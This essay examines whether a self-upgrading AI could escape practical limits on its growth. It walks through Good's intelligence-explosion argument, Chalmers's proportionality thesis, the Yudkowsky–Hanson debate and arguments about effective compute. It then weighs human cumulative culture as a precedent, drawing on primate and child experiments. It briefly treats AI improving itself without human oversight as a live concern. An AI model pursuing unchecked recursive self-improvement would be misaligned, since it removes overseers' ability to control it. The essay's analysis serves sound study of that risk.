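# Whether growing intelligence could remove the practical limits on self-upgrading systems, and whether human culture is a precedent

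## What does it mean for a system to upgrade itself without practical limit?

A self-upgrading system is one that can change the parts of itself that determine how well it thinks or learns. Some writers argue that a designed mind with this ability would meet few practical limits, because the function of intelligence is to find ways around limits. They add that people have already done something similar, though more slowly and less completely, by handing down language, number systems, writing and science that improved their thinking over thousands of years. Anthropologists, physicists, computer scientists and economists all have evidence on whether the human case is a fair precedent and whether the conclusion about machines follows.

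### Good's argument

The machine half of the argument goes back to the statistician I. J. Good, who had worked alongside Alan Turing. Good (1965), in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, defined such a machine as one that can "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". The inference that follows takes only a sentence or two in the original. Spelled out, it has four steps:

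1. Designing machines is an intellectual activity.
2. An ultraintelligent machine surpasses people at every intellectual activity, so it is a better designer of machines than people are.
3. It can therefore design a machine better than any that people can design. If people designed it, that means a machine better than itself.
4. The new machine is a better designer again, and the same reasoning applies to it.

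Good named the result an "intelligence explosion" and expected it to leave human intelligence far behind. Three years earlier, *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence* (Good, 1962) gave a plainer version of the idea. It proposed starting with a machine that has the latent intelligence of a small lizard, moving on to a human baby at many times the expense, and then to a baby Newton for a small percentage more. People would educate this last machine, teach it how it was built, and ask it to design a larger and more economical one. Good guessed that this would happen in 1978. The date was wrong, but the proposed steps do not depend on it.

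The weak point is step 4. The reasoning shows at most that each machine is better than the last, not by how much. The philosopher David Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, supplied the missing assumption, which he called the proportionality thesis: an increase in intelligence always brings a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems. If the thesis holds and every machine is 10% more capable than its maker, 49 generations bring a hundredfold gain. Chalmers thought the thesis was the most promising part of the argument for an opponent to challenge.

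Recursive self-improvement is a loop in which each improved system helps to make the next improvement, with or without human help. An intelligence explosion is a period in which that loop makes capability rise at an accelerating rate. The loop can run without causing an explosion. In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, the Oxford philosopher Toby Ord (2026) defines recursive self-improvement broadly enough to include cases where people still do almost all the work, or where the gains quickly fizzle out. In this broad sense, recursive self-improvement is already happening, and the current worry is about who oversees it. Jared Kaplan (2026), chief science officer of the AI company Anthropic, insisted in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that "we must avoid recursive self-improvement without human oversight".

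### What exactly improves

Learning a fact can make a system more capable, but it is not an upgrade in the sense used here. A person who learns the French word for bread does not learn the next word any faster. Similarly, an AI agent that saves a note about which date format a database accepts does not learn the next fact any faster.

Improving a method of learning is different, because it helps every time the method is used again. A student who switches from rereading notes to practising recall learns more from later study sessions. An AI system can do the same by improving its own evaluator, the test or judge that determines which of its answers count as good, so that it learns more from each later round of training.

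Redesigning the learner goes further still and changes the machinery that does the learning. For a person this would mean something like an implant that enlarged working memory, and for an AI system it would mean designing a new architecture and training a successor that uses it.

Published research covers this range unevenly. Chen, Wang and Qu surveyed 1,250 papers for *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (2026) and found that nearly all of them study what they call bounded self-refinement, in which a system improves against a fixed outside standard such as a proof checker or a test suite. Systems that also rewrite the standard, with no person reviewing the change, are rare. The survey covers only published work, which is an important gap because the most advanced work of this kind goes on inside companies.

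There is no sharp line between a better method and a new learner, and human culture is a borderline case. Chalmers lists education among the possible ways to enhance a brain, along with drugs, genes and surgery, and adds that a brain embedded in a rich enough environment of tools might count as an extended mind. A literate adult might be the same learner as an illiterate one, but with better methods, or writing might have become part of the learner. How useful human culture is as a precedent depends partly on which view is right.

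The word "self" is similarly loose. In *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement*, the critic Eryk Salvaggio (2026) asks what the self in self-improvement is, and points out that something has to generate the signal that guides each improvement and something has to change that signal. A single model hardly upgrades itself, because people and other programs still supply much of what improves it. If the self is instead a whole company, including its researchers and computers, then self-upgrading is ordinary and firms have done it for a long time. This broader definition fits the comparison with culture, where a group improves the minds of its members, but it also makes the claim less surprising.

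### Hard limits and practical limits

A hard limit is set by physics or proved by mathematics, and no design can exceed it. For example, no signal can travel faster than light. A practical limit stops a system with given methods and resources, but better ones might overcome it.

A footnote in Good's 1962 essay shows how hard it can be to tell a practical limit from a fundamental one. In it, Good considers why people are not much more intelligent than they are. One possibility is that the human head is already about as large as it can be without making us top-heavy. That is a practical limit, and it applies only to creatures that have to carry their brains around; a computer can fill a warehouse. Another possibility is that any brain, natural or artificial, runs into insuperable problems of organisation beyond a certain number of neurons, as businesses and countries do when they grow too large.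 More space would not remove that limit. Good thought other explanations more acceptable but had no way to rule this one out.

Getting past an obstacle shows that it was practical. A claim that an obstacle is hard, meaning that no system could get past it, needs the support of a proof or a well-tested physical law. Most obstacles in this subject have not yet been overcome or shown to be hard, which is one reason informed people disagree so widely about them.

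### Three meanings of "few limits"

On one reading, **there is no ceiling** and capability rises forever. Chalmers gives a theoretical example in which each machine designs a successor twice as fast as itself. If the time one round takes, known as the generation time, starts at two years and halves each round, infinitely many rounds fit into four years. Chalmers immediately sets this result aside because relativity and quantum mechanics, or even a finite supply of energy, rule it out. Almost nobody defends this reading. Ord works with equations that reach infinity on a finite date, but is not sure that anyone in the field expects that to happen. Good's 1962 remark that it was "odds on" that no ceiling exists was about a low ceiling, at which machines' work would seem uninspired by the standards of gifted people. So showing that growth must stop somewhere does not refute the serious versions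 of the argument.

**The ceiling is very high.** In this sense, capability levels off, but so far above the human level that the limit hardly matters at present. Chalmers thinks it would be surprising if evolution had recently come close to the upper bound of possible intelligence. Ord compares the path to an S-shaped curve. He notes that if the curve flattens many factors of ten above its start, a model of explosive growth could describe most of the climb well and fail only near the end.

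**Progress does not slow much before it reaches the ceiling.** This is a separate claim, which a high ceiling does not establish. Forethought's *How Far Can AI Progress Before Hitting Effective Physical Limits?* (2025), a note from a research group that takes the idea of an intelligence explosion seriously, grants that progress could slow long before it reaches physical limits, either because of regulation or because each further improvement takes more effort than the last. In Chalmers's example of diminishing returns, a 10% gain in intelligence leads to a 5% gain in the next generation, then 2.5%, and so on. The total gain never exceeds about 21%, however many generations follow and however high the ceiling is.

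The best-known recent attack, Thorstad's *Against the singularity hypothesis* (2024), targets this third claim. Thorstad argues that defenders of an intelligence explosion have given too little reason to expect accelerating growth to *last*, not that an explosion is physically impossible. His cautionary example is human population, which grew so fast for much of the twentieth century that a famous 1960 model projected it would become infinite in 2026. The pace of growth matters a great deal, since a thousandfold increase takes almost 350 years at 2% a year but only twenty years with a doubling every two years.

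To upgrade "without practical limit", then, a system needs both a high ceiling and a fairly clear run towards it.

### Measuring the room for improvement

Intelligence has no agreed unit, so researchers often measure the room for improvement in effective compute, which is computing power multiplied by the efficiency of the software that uses it. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) writes this as *A* × *C*, where *C* is the number of arithmetic operations spent on training a model and *A* is a multiplier for better algorithms. Increases are usually given in orders of magnitude, or factors of ten, so a thousandfold increase is three orders of magnitude.

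Suppose a company trains a model with 10²⁵ operations. A year later it uses four times as many to train the next model, and its software now needs only a sixth of the computation to reach any given level of ability. (Epoch AI's *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* estimates a yearly reduction of about this size.) Measured against the first year's software, effective compute has grown 4 × 6 = 24 times, or about 1.4 orders of magnitude. A second such year would bring the total growth to 576 times, or about 2.8 orders of magnitude. *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill, 2025) estimates that in recent years, every three orders of magnitude have produced a jump in ability as large as the one from OpenAI's GPT-3 to GPT-4.

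Effective compute measures the input to a system, and a thousand times the input does not make the system a thousand times as clever. The multiplier also depends on the size of the model, because some software improvements do little for small models and a lot for large ones. In a hypothetical example from Davidson (2026), *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, the same technique might save a factor of 1.1 in a training run of 10²⁰ operations and a factor of 4 in one of 10²⁵. The choice of scale can also make the same growth look explosive or modest. Chalmers concedes that for almost any measure of intelligence on which the argument for an intelligence explosion succeeds, there is a rescaled one, perhaps logarithmic, on which it fails. Describing what a system can do at each level avoids this problem, but abilities are harder to plot on a graph.

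### The argument in four premises

With these terms in place, the case for few practical limits runs as follows:

1. Intelligence finds ways around obstacles, including obstacles to its own growth.
2. Human culture has already shown this happening.
3. Designed systems can do it better than people can.
4. The limits that remain are far off.

Therefore a self-upgrading system would meet few limits that matter in practice.

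Premise 1 is a claim about what kind of process intelligence is. Chalmers notes that most feedback loops in nature stop when they run out of energy or some other resource. In *Reducing Long-Term Catastrophic Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Yudkowsky, Salamon and colleagues restate Good's idea as a reason to think intelligence is different, because machines that had made themselves smarter would see more ways to improve. Does reinvesting intelligence really distinguish it from a fire or a growing population, whose growth also drives more growth?

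Premise 2 rests on cumulative culture, meaning socially learned knowledge that builds up over generations beyond what one individual could invent. The historical question is whether this shared knowledge or individual brainpower set humans apart. A second question is whether culture was an evolutionary transition (a change in what carries inherited information or in what counts as the individual that evolves) or something more modest. A third is how much room for improvement human learning reveals.

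The issue with premise 3 is whether the comparison with people holds for machines. People improved their methods enormously while their brains stayed much the same. A designed system might be able to change both its methods and its equivalent of a brain, but it might also lack things that made human culture work.

Premise 4 covers several kinds of limit. Physics bounds how much computation a given amount of energy can support, and theorems in logic bound what any program can prove or predict. Another possible limit, which economists model with equations, is that research gets harder faster than the researchers get better. Bottlenecks are scarce inputs that hold back the whole process however plentiful the other inputs are. The usual candidates are chips, experiments and factories.

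The four premises are not equally important to the argument. Premise 2 is evidence for premise 1, so if the human precedent fails, the argument loses its best example and has to rely on theory, but its conclusion could still be true. If "far off" in premise 4 refers only to hard limits, that premise shows only that there is a lot of room for improvement. The claim that a system could keep improving towards those limits without obstruction then depends entirely on premise 1.

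## Why might intelligence remove limits that stop other processes?

Intelligent agents can look for ways around obstacles that would stop a physical process, and much of the case for few practical limits rests on this difference. A fire goes out when it reaches a river, but a person may build a bridge or look for a boat. The AI theorist Yudkowsky (2013), in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, illustrated the difference with a nuclear reactor. If an operator pushes a neutron-absorbing rod into a heap of uranium bricks, the reaction dies down, and the bricks do not push the rod out or rearrange themselves so that it absorbs fewer neutrons. People and firms, however, often try another route to a goal when one fails or costs too much. Yudkowsky therefore expected economics, which studies how agents seek the best return on their resources, to describe a self-upgrading system better than physics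 would.

### Returns on cognitive reinvestment

Yudkowsky calls the central quantity "returns on cognitive reinvestment". Investing in more computing power, faster computers or better algorithms yields cognitive labour, meaning the work of thinking. Some of that labour goes into building larger, faster or better-designed minds, which supply more labour, and the cycle repeats. The outcome depends on how much each round adds to the next.

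In a nuclear reactor, *k* is the average number of new neutrons that each neutron leads to. The number of neutrons dies away if *k* stays below 1 and keeps growing if it stays above 1. In the first human-made critical reaction, which Enrico Fermi oversaw in Chicago in December 1942, *k* was only 1.0006, and the neutron count doubled every two minutes. Growth was that slow because about 0.6% of the neutrons emerge after a delay, and the reaction could not have sustained itself without them. If *k* had been 1.0006 for the immediate neutrons alone, the count would have doubled every tenth of a second. The speed of a process that feeds itself therefore depends on how long each round takes as well as how much it produces.

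Yudkowsky used the reactor to distinguish three views of what would happen if an AI invested in improving itself. He did not offer the reactor as evidence about minds.

If *k* is below 1, successive gains shrink toward zero. Many problems in computer science need exponentially more computing for each equal step in performance, so the return on *w* units of work might be only log(*w*). With logarithms to base 10, 1,000 units of work return 3 units. Adding those 3 to the original 1,000 raises the return to about 3.0013, and further rounds hardly change it. Chalmers's series of 10%, 5% and 2.5% gains also shrinks, with a *k* of one half.

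If *k* is slightly above 1, artificial minds join the world economy much as extra skilled workers would, and growth speeds up gradually. Yudkowsky attributed roughly this view to the economist Robin Hanson. An explosion needs a *k* well above 1 and a short generation time. The argument for expecting both is that people have never been able to use the gains from farming, science or computers to give themselves larger brains, faster neurons or better neural algorithms. An AI could make improvements of this kind to itself, so it should grow faster than we have.

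For that to happen, the system must be much better at computer science than the people who built it. It must find most of its gains in computing power that it already has or can quickly rent, because building chip factories would lengthen every round. The gains must also keep coming until the system is far ahead of people. Yudkowsky used interest rates to explain why quick rounds matter. An investment that grows by a tenth of a percent every hour, with the gains reinvested each time, grows about 6,300-fold in a year. That is far more than an investment that grows a hundredfold in a year, even though the hourly rate sounds worse.

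Even at a slower pace, progress without practical limits requires returns that hold up as the system uses up the easy improvements. The historical evidence on whether they would is mixed. In Yudkowsky's examples, exponentially more computing power gives a fixed chess program only linear gains in rating, while Intel's spending on chip development rose exponentially and the power of its chips rose even faster. The number of scientific papers was doubling about every 27 years, with no clear sign that the world was changing any faster as a result. Yudkowsky concluded that no single law covers all these cases and that a forecast needs a model of what causes the growth.

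Human brains did all the research behind past chip development, and they stayed the same throughout. Yudkowsky asked what would happen if the researchers themselves ran on computers and sped up with each new generation of chips. In theory, the doubling time would halve again and again, as in Chalmers's example of ever-faster designers. Yudkowsky did not take that literally either, but he thought that a trend measured while human minds stayed the same probably understates what would happen once the minds improved too. That inference is reasonable as long as the difficulty of improving chips does not grow as fast as the researchers speed up.

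### A mind with no fixed part

Yudkowsky had explained five years earlier, in *Optimization and the Singularity* (2008), why he expected a mind that edits its own design to differ in kind from everything before it. He described the history of life as a series of optimising processes, each of which searches a vast number of possible designs for the few that work. (Anyone who jumbles the parts of a car at random will almost never get something that moves.)

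Natural selection came first, and it takes hundreds of generations to have much effect and millions of years to produce a complex new design. Animal brains find solutions faster, but what a cat learns is lost when the cat dies. Human brains can work on almost any problem, and a programmer can design a machine with a hundred interdependent parts in an afternoon. Language and writing also let people's results accumulate.

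In *The Coming Technological Singularity*, the mathematician and science-fiction writer Vinge (1993) argued that people can solve many problems thousands of times faster than natural selection because they can simulate possible solutions in their heads. Natural selection has to test every design in the real world, where animals with bad designs die or leave fewer offspring. Vinge thought that machines able to run such simulations much faster would make the future as different from the human past as humans are from other animals.

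Imagined trials save time only if the model behind them is accurate. An engineer can calculate whether a bridge will stand because other people have already measured the strength of steel. With a new material, someone first has to break samples to measure its strength. Faster simulation reduces the number of real trials but does not eliminate them.

In Yudkowsky's account, every process so far has relied on a search mechanism that hardly changes. Natural selection has produced cats and butterflies, but very rarely anything that improves natural selection itself. The exceptions are cells, DNA and sex, and biologists organise the history of life around them. Science improves people's methods, but scientists have much the same brains as the first farmers. A mind that could rewrite its own design could change any part of its search mechanism, though the laws of physics would still limit it.

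One reader commenting on the essay objected that brains do change themselves. In blind people, the visual cortex comes to process braille, and in taxi drivers, the hippocampus, a region involved in memory, grows. These changes are real, but they follow learning rules that nobody can yet edit, so Yudkowsky's distinction still holds.

A harder objection to answer is that gains shrink as methods approach the best possible one. For example, a better way of sorting a list of *n* items can cut the work from about *n*² steps to about *n* log *n*, but this gives no reason to expect a later method to do it in one step. A system with full access to its own design might still find that much better designs are rare or do not exist.

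Even if intelligence differs in kind from other processes, its effect could be large or small. Yudkowsky accepted that a weak system with access to its own code would achieve nothing, like a chimpanzee told to rewrite its brain. He also expected fairly little from small changes to the fixed part. He guessed that a series of drugs, each adding five IQ points, might shorten the world economy's doubling time from roughly fifteen years to about seven.

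### A list of obstacles and a way round each

In *Why an Intelligence Explosion is Probable*, the AI researchers Loosemore and Goertzel (2011) went through a list of possible obstacles one at a time. The list came from the futurist Anders Sandberg, who had asked an email group what most limits how fast intelligence can amplify itself. They assumed there was already an AI that matched the best human researchers and understood its own design, and asked whether anything on the list would keep it from reaching 100 to 1,000 times the human level. They made no claim about anything beyond that range.

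- **Economic growth and available investment.** A working system of this kind would attract money whatever the state of the economy. Governments would compete to develop it, on the scale of the Apollo programme.
- **Slow experiments.** Some physical processes take time, but a cleverer experimenter may find a quicker way to get the same information. Companies complain that research staff are scarce, not that nature is too slow.
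- **Software complexity.** If the AI cannot improve its own code, it can leave the code alone and develop hardware that runs it a thousand times faster.
- **Hardware.** An AI that needed a supercomputer would be hard to copy, which would slow the early stages. Costs would then fall, and the growing number of copies would help to lower them further.
- **Bandwidth.** Separate AIs can work on separate problems, so they would seldom have to wait for each other. Limited connections inside one AI might restrict its working memory, but its clock speed could rise a great deal first.
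- **Delays from the speed of light.** Signals in the brain travel so slowly that an electronic equivalent could run a thousand times faster before these delays mattered much.

They also answered a suggestion not on Sandberg's list, that human-level thought needs quantum computing. If it did, they argued, engineers would develop suitable quantum computers, and the explosion would come a little later.

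In most of these replies, the obstacle blocks one method, but a different method reaches the same goal. For example, better software and faster hardware both increase what a system can do, so if one is blocked, the other is still available.

Chess programmers, for example, have used better methods in place of hardware. IBM's Deep Blue had a rating of about 2,700 and ran at 11.8 billion operations per second. By the figures Yudkowsky collected, the later program Deep Rybka 3 reached 3,202 on an ordinary processor with about a fifth of that computing power.

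### When substitution fails

Loosemore and Goertzel's argument from substitution relies heavily on one substitute, faster hardware, which is their answer to software complexity, limited bandwidth inside the machine and light delays. But they acknowledge that developing faster hardware takes experiments, some of which may be slow. If those experiments cannot be sped up, several of the other obstacles remain.

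It is also unclear how much speed alone can achieve. Vinge asked whether a dog's mind, run very fast for a thousand years of dog life, would ever arrive at a human insight. This is a weaker objection to Loosemore and Goertzel's argument, which starts with a mind at the level of a top researcher. A thousand years of such a researcher's work would surely produce something. But one of their examples is an AI that goes from school physics to the theory of relativity in a day. At a thousand times human speed, a day amounts to about 2.7 years of thought, so the AI would also have to be an exceptional physicist.

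Intelligence cannot find a substitute for an input that every route to the goal needs. Suppose that research on better AI spends 90% of its time on thinking and 10% on waiting for experiments, and that nothing can replace or shorten the experiments. If the thinking becomes a thousand times faster, the research becomes only about ten times faster, because the waiting takes as long as before. Even infinitely fast thinking could not make the research more than ten times faster.

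Loosemore and Goertzel reply that it would be a strange coincidence if laboratories had run short of scientists and reached the top speed for experiments at the same time. They use similar reasoning about light delays, where it works well because silicon was never available to evolution. It works less well for laboratories, because a sensible manager hires scientists only until spending the same money on equipment would add more. Scientists and equipment should then be scarce together, so a shortage of scientists is poor evidence that experiments could go much faster.

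Sandberg also asked about speed, whereas most of the replies are about whether the process would stop. Loosemore and Goertzel can accept delays because their definition of an explosion is broad enough to include a century-long rise to a thousand times the human level, or about 7% growth a year.

The argument from substitution also risks becoming unfalsifiable. Yudkowsky dramatised the problem in *Surprised by Brains* (2008), a dialogue between two imaginary observers who have watched evolution and have just noticed the first humans. The sceptic asks how brains could ever build complex machinery without ribosomes, the parts of a cell that make proteins. The believer answers that they will think of a way, and the sceptic complains that this treats brains as "magic fairy dust". Readers know that the believer was right, and even too cautious, since the believer's boldest forecast is that brains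 a billion years in the future might take ten years to design a machine with a thousand parts.

"They will think of a way" applies equally well to every obstacle, including hard limits. Someone could just as easily have predicted that brains would find a way to send signals faster than light. In the comments, Yudkowsky conceded that the dialogue was a surface analogy, meant mainly to convey how surprising intelligence would have seemed beforehand. The dialogue gives a good reason not to dismiss a solution merely because nobody can describe it yet, but it doesn't show how often such solutions turn up.

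To be testable, the argument would need to name the substitute and estimate how much of the scarce input it could replace. The reply about silicon and neurons comes close, because it gives a replacement and a factor of a thousand, but the reply about experiments gives neither a substitute nor an estimate. Yudkowsky later asked all sides, including his own, for more rigour. In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, he proposed that people state their assumptions about returns as explicit curves that others could check against history.

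### Many small improvements or a few deep ones

Hanson approached the question through the history of innovation. He and Yudkowsky debated it online in late 2008, and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute later published the exchange as *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (2013). Hanson began with an imaginary company, UberTool, which plans to privately use its tools to improve its tools until it can dominate most industries. He asked what would persuade an investor that this plan had even a tiny chance of working.

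Hanson then gave the real case of Douglas Engelbart, an engineer who understood in 1962 that computers could help people build better computer tools. Engelbart's team developed hypertext and the mouse, and in 1968 demonstrated them, along with video conferencing and email, to a thousand professionals. Hanson thought these were close to ideal conditions for a runaway. But the tools did not make the team radically productive, even at improving tools, and Engelbart lost most of his funding in the early 1970s. Hanson's explanation was that most tools need thousands of small insights as well as a few key ones, and that the small ones accumulate in a large community of builders and users.

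Hanson had a related objection to the mathematics. In a real economy, dozens of factors speed each other up, and the usual result is steady exponential growth with rare jumps to a faster rate. A theorist who models only two of these factors and omits the rest, including diminishing returns, can easily get growth that goes to infinity. A real explosion would require the feedback among factors to be much stronger than everything that slows it.

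Yudkowsky answered that minds differ from other tools. The computer mouse left its users' brains unchanged, whereas a better mental architecture would improve whatever was doing the inventing. He thought intelligence was mostly a matter of architecture, and that architecture was "mostly about deep insights". He also thought scientists spend so much effort on red herrings and on ideas they should have dropped that the thinking part of research could improve by a factor of 1,000 or more. His argument would also fit a rise in intelligence that took two years, rather than the week Hanson had supposed.

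Hanson replied that he could tell a car's bumper was too heavy without having any idea how to make a car. The comparison is fair, because flaws in human thinking are evidence that better minds are possible, but not that they are easy to design.

They also disagreed about who would benefit from each improvement. Hanson observed that farming and industry had given their pioneers a much smaller advantage than earlier breakthroughs such as the origin of life, mainly because information leaked more easily between competitors. Yudkowsky replied in the comments on *Surprised by Brains* that a person cannot simply adopt an improved brain algorithm. That would keep people from sharing the gains directly, but would not stop other AIs from copying them.

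Hanson has held to his view since. In an interview with the grantmaker Open Philanthropy (2016), he compared intelligence to an economy of many industries. A software advance may put Google ahead in its own field but does not let Google beat every other firm in the world. According to the research group AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson*, the evidence he would like to see in this dispute includes examples of large, "lumpy" innovations that made a big difference to performance.

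Hanson argues mainly against a "local" explosion, in which a single AI and a small team start with tiny resources and one big innovation in software architecture sets off rapid gains. He describes this scenario in a passage from his book *The Age of Em*, reproduced in *Hanson on intelligence explosion, from Age of Em* (Muehlhauser, 2016). His target is narrower than the claim that self-upgrading systems would meet few practical limits, and a person can doubt a local explosion and still expect enormous growth. In 2008, Hanson suggested that the next great economic transition would bring a doubling time of between a week and a month. Even at the slower rate, an economy would grow about 4,000-fold in a year.

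If he is right about small improvements, the system most likely to keep upgrading itself is a large population rather than a single mind. AIs could make up much of that population, since engineers can copy an expert AI as many times as their hardware allows. The AIs' progress would depend on how freely they and their owners shared findings and how quickly they could test thousands of small changes.

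## Did culture or individual brainpower set humans apart?

Hanson and Yudkowsky's dispute over whether progress comes from a few deep insights or thousands of small ones has a close parallel in anthropology. Between 50,000 and 60,000 years ago, tropical foragers began to spread out of Africa. By 5,000 years ago, their descendants lived in almost every habitat on land except Antarctica and some Pacific islands. Genetic change played only a small part in adapting them to these places. Anthropologists disagree about whether the main cause was individual reasoning or the knowledge that people inherited from one another. Reasoning would make humans a precedent for a clever mind that thinks its way round obstacles, while inherited knowledge would make them a precedent for a population that accumulates solutions.

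### Two accounts of human success

The psychologist Steven Pinker argues in *The cognitive niche* (2010) that reasoning did the most to set humans apart. Apart from fruit, nearly everything an animal eats is part of another organism that is harmed by losing it. Plants evolve poisons and prey animals evolve speed, and the animals that eat them need many generations to evolve a response. People can work out a response within a lifetime by reasoning about cause and effect. Their prey can adapt to a new trap only at the pace of natural selection, so people win these arms races easily.

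Pinker's example is a Yanomamö armadillo hunt in the Amazon. The hunters recognised an occupied burrow by a cloud of insects at its entrance, burned material from old termite nests to fill it with smoke, and sealed the other exits where smoke escaped. After they had dug several holes without reaching the animal, one man pushed a knotted vine down the burrow and twirled it while the others listened at the surface for the knot, which showed them where to dig. Pinker notes that the hunters had inherited some of this knowledge and improvised the rest.

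In *The cultural niche*, Boyd, Richerson and Henrich (2011) accept that people are probably better than chimpanzees at planning and causal reasoning, but deny that this explains human success. They ask the reader to imagine being marooned in November on King William Island, in the Canadian Arctic, and then list what the local Inuit knew. Winter footwear had five layers. The sewing needles made holes narrower than the thread. The only materials for a bow were driftwood, horn and antler, which make poor long bows, so the Inuit built short ones with a backward curve and lashed a web of sinew along the back to take the strain. Boyd and colleagues doubt that any newcomer could work all this out alone.

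Both sides agree that people learn from each other, but they disagree about what this achieves. On the cognitive account, copying spreads the effort of making a discovery over everyone who uses it. Boyd and colleagues reply that easy copying does not by itself make a population better adapted. Suppose that working out how to live in a place brings in 10 units of food but takes effort worth 3 units, leaving 7. The first imitators copy people who have done the work and keep all 10, so imitation spreads. Soon many imitators are copying other imitators, and some of what they copy is out of date because conditions have changed. Imitation stops spreading when its average return has fallen to 7, which leaves the population no better off than if nobody had copied.

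Copying helps the whole population only if it also improves the stock of knowledge. Boyd and colleagues suggest that people can think for themselves when the clues are good and copy when they are not. People can also start from a design their parents improved, or combine the best features of several successful people's tools. An Inuit hunter who copied the bow of the best local maker and the sinew plaiting of a fine hunter in the next community might end up with a better bow than either of them had, without anyone inventing anything new. Intelligence still matters in this account, but people use much of it to choose whom and what to copy.

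### How the ratchet works

The usual name for this accumulation comes from Tomasello, Kruger and Ratner (1993), in *Cultural learning*. They called it the "ratchet effect", after the toothed wheel that turns one way and cannot slip back. It works in a cycle:

1. Someone starts a practice, and others copy it faithfully.
2. Someone modifies it to deal with a new problem.
3. The group keeps the modified version, and learners copy that one instead.
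4. The next modification starts from there.

Faithful copying matters because errors accumulate over many steps. If a technique has 20 steps and a learner gets each one right 90% of the time, the learner will copy the whole technique correctly only about 12% of the time. At 99% per step, that rises to about 82%.

Small modifications matter because they are easier to get right. Boyd and colleagues point out that a small random change to a decent bow has about an even chance of improving it, while a large one will nearly always make it worse. A cultural learner starts close to the best design so far, whereas a lone inventor starts far from a good design, and whatever the inventor learns is lost at death.

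The kayak keel of West Greenland began with one hunter's deliberate experiments and was improved by accident and other people's copying. Hunters there found that their kayaks veered off course before they could aim a gun. In 1824 a prominent hunter, Jens Reimer, fastened a partly submerged wooden plate to the stern, in imitation of European ships' rudders. It was noisy and tended to come loose, but younger hunters copied it. They made it badly and, out of embarrassment, hid their work below the waterline. The plate worked in that position, and fifty years of small changes produced the modern keel.

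Some tasks require more faithful copying than others. In *Evolutionary neuroscience of cumulative culture*, Stout and Hecht (2017) describe experiments in which chains of learners improved paper aeroplanes and spaghetti towers, even when each learner saw only finished objects. Harder tasks may require learners to copy the method as well.

### What apes and children copy

Psychologists distinguish imitation, which reproduces someone's method, from emulation, which pursues the same result by whatever means the learner already has. Nagell, Olguin and Tomasello (1993), in *Processes of social learning in the tool use of chimpanzees (Pan troglodytes)*, tested for the difference using a rake and an out-of-reach object. Chimpanzees and two-year-old children each watched a person use the rake in one of two ways. The children used the method they had seen. The chimpanzees did better than those that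 had seen no demonstration, but they behaved the same whichever method they had watched. They had apparently learned that the rake could bring in the object, but not how the person had used it.

In *The social learning of tool use by orangutans (Pongo pygmaeus)*, Call and Tomasello repeated the test with 16 orangutans, eight for each method, and again found no difference between the groups.

Tomasello, Kruger and Ratner describe an experiment in which chimpanzees raised by people copied new actions on objects about as well as two-year-old children, while other chimpanzees rarely did. Nobody had trained them to imitate. Their humanlike upbringing had brought out this ability, so some of the gap between species in these tests comes from culture itself.

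A much larger comparison tested whether human children are cleverer than other apes in every area. Herrmann, Call and colleagues (2007), in *Humans Have Evolved Specialized Skills of Social Cognition*, gave 16 kinds of task to 105 German children aged two and a half, 106 chimpanzees and 32 orangutans. The physical tasks included tracking hidden rewards, comparing quantities and choosing a tool that would work. The social tasks included learning from a demonstration, following someone's gaze and understanding a pointing hand.

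| Average share of trials correct | Children | Chimpanzees | Orangutans |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physical tasks | about 68% | about 68% | about 59% |
| Social tasks | about 74% | 33–36% | 33–36% |

The children led only on the social tasks, which fits the idea that children start with special skills for absorbing culture and build their other abilities on them. If humans simply had more general intelligence, the children should have led on both kinds of task.

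The result does not settle whether culture or individual brainpower set humans apart. The chimpanzees were ten years old on average, so the test compared toddlers with much more mature apes, and human reasoning develops a great deal after age two and a half. The experimenters were also all human, which may have made the social tasks easier for the children. Even among the physical tasks, the children did better at those that required judging causes before acting, while the chimpanzees did better at the one that involved using a stick.

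### A puzzle box in three stages

Dean, Kendal and colleagues (2012), in *Identification of the Social and Cognitive Processes Underlying Human Cumulative Culture*, looked for the ratchet directly. Their puzzle box had three stages, each building on the last. Sliding a door released a small reward. Pressing a button let the door slide further and released a better one. Turning a dial let it slide further again and released the best. Animals could win carrot, then apple, then grapes, and children could win increasingly large and attractive stickers.

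Eight groups of three- and four-year-olds had two and a half hours with the box, and 15 of the 35 children reached the last stage. Four chimpanzee groups had 30 hours each, and one of the 33 chimpanzees reached the last stage while another four reached the second. Dean and colleagues then trained a female from each of four further groups to solve the whole box in front of the others, but this helped little. Capuchin monkeys had 53 hours, and only two reached the second stage.

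The children worked on the box together. Dean and colleagues counted 23 instances of teaching, such as "push that button there", and 215 occasions when a child gave away a sticker. They saw no such teaching or voluntary gifts of food among the animals. All 15 children who reached the last stage had received teaching or gifts or had mostly matched what they saw others do. Of the eight who made no progress, seven had no such support. The team also tested some other explanations for the animals' failure, such as theft of rewards or high-ranking animals monopolizing the box, and found no evidence for them.

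The experiment lacked an important control group, children working alone. Reindl, Gwilliams and colleagues (2020), in *Skills and motivations underlying children's cumulative cultural learning*, gave the same box to 35 children one at a time, for up to 20 minutes each. Nine of them reached the last stage without help. Children in groups did better on average, and 15 of them reached the last stage, but that difference was small enough to be due to chance. The difference was clearer among the children who never solved even the first stage, who numbered 19 working alone and eight in groups. Being in a group may mainly have encouraged children to try.

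Reindl and colleagues explain that researchers use "cumulative culture" in two senses. Some mean any process in which a practice improves as people pass it on. Others also require the result to be beyond what one individual could invent, a standard the puzzle box does not meet. Young children may not be able to meet it either. In *Young children fail to generate an additive ratchet effect*, Reindl and Tennie (2018) found no such accumulation when they gave children an open-ended building task. The puzzle box results still show a large difference between children and other primates, but they are weak evidence that social learning took the children beyond what they could do individually.

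### Skills that animals learn but do not invent

Two experiments in 2024 undermined researchers' long-held view that only humans can learn from others a skill too hard to invent alone.

Alice Bridges, Lars Chittka and colleagues gave bumblebees a box in which a bee had to push a blue tab out of the way and then push a red one to reach sugar water. No bee in colonies without a demonstrator opened the box, even with up to 24 days to try. The researchers trained demonstrators by adding a temporary reward after the first push, because the bees would not learn an unrewarded step otherwise. Five of 15 untrained bees learned the full sequence from a demonstrator without ever receiving the temporary reward.

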